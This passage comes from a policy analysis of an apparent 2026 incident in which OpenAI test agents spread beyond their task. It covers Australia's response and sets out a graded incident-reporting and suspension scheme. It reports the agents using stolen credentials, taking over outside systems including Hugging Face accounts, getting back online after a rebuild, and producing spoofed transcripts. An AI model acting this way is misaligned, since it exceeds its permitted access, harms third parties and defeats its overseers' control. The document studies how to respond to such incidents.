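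The government's own rapid review produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning model actions that developers didn't intend. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government released the recommendations without the findings, so outsiders can't see what the review concluded about the delays on either side.

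Accepting the recommendations created no new duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) found that they contain no deadline or start date for reporting. The government also plans an AI safety regulator and may create an offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a company facing prosecution would have a reason to keep validating the facts for as long as it can instead of reporting.

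Head Topics also states that the agent broke no current law. The evidence for this is thin, since the Australian Federal Police said they hadn't opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime.

### A graded scheme for a similar attack

A government could combine early notice with limits on what it may do at each stage. The scheme below is an illustration with assumed numbers.

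| Stage | Trigger | Measures | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about an agent is false | Notify a government contact, preserve logs, put responders on call | 7 days |
| Confirmed spread | Records from two sources show agents acting together to take over systems outside their task | Suspend the workload, warn possible targets | 14 days |
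| Exceptional powers | At least a 5% chance that, within a week, the agents will kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage that suspension can't prevent | Government orders to disconnect networks or data centres | 7 days |

A named official could renew each stage, but only by giving written reasons. The 5% figure comes from the cost-loss rule, assuming that a week's disconnection would cost $50 million and avoid $1 billion in losses. An order that would interrupt hospitals or payments would need a much higher threshold.

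Under this scheme, OpenAI would have notified the government and preserved its logs on 27 June. It would have had another eight days to read the logs before the evidence of 5 July confirmed that the agents were spreading. Its later review found that agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts in May. OpenAI doesn't think that misuse was connected to the July attack, but finding it sooner would have identified Hugging Face as a possible target. A warning on 5 July would have given Hugging Face six days to prepare.

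The suspension would have lasted until 19 July, so the tests would not have been running on 11 July. But when OpenAI rebuilt its service in early July, the agents found another way online within days. If it had made the same repairs and restarted on 19 July, the attack might have come later that month. A suspension reduces the danger only if someone uses the time to find the cause. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Two weeks might be enough for a narrow investigation, and its results would give the official a basis for renewing the suspension.

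The intrusion would never have met the trigger for exceptional powers. The agents had credentials and data from one company, which removed the agents within days, and nothing suggested a 5% chance of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Even on 16 July, when the attacker was unknown, the sensible response was to warn others.

### If investigators blame the wrong company

Attackers often work through other people's computers. These agents launched part of the attack from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, so an investigator who saw only that traffic could have blamed the customer. Evidence from the agents could also mislead an investigator, because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze.

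Suppose a similar attack is still under way and investigators think one of four developers is responsible, with each equally likely. Suspending one developer's tests costs $5 million, and suspending the right one avoids $100 million of damage. Each developer has a 25% chance of being the source, far above the 5% threshold, so the cost-loss rule supports suspending all four. This would cost $20 million and leave a net gain of $80 million, but three of the suspensions would be false activations against innocent companies.

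It may be better to wait a day and compare records. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on the same day that OpenAI found the stolen credentials. If investigators could identify the right developer within a day, they would suspend only that one, at a cost of $5 million. Waiting would be better as long as more than $85 million of damage could still be prevented afterward. In a faster attack, waiting would not be better, and the government would need a way to compensate the developers it had suspended by mistake.

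The measures taken on suspicion do fairly little harm if the attribution is wrong. A wrongly suspected developer would have to preserve its logs and answer some questions, and those logs would help clear it. Warning possible targets doesn't require attribution. On 16 July, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, four days before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it. The scheme should therefore allow warnings as soon as investigators confirm the spread, and require matching records from the victim and the developer before a government suspends anything.

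A false attribution is most dangerous at the top of the scale. If a government disconnected the wrong developer's data centres, it would cut off that company's customers while the agents behind the attack kept running, which would be both a false activation and a missed one. The seven-day expiry would limit the damage to the customers but wouldn't stop the attack, so the responders investigating other suspects should stay on call even after an official thinks the source has been found.
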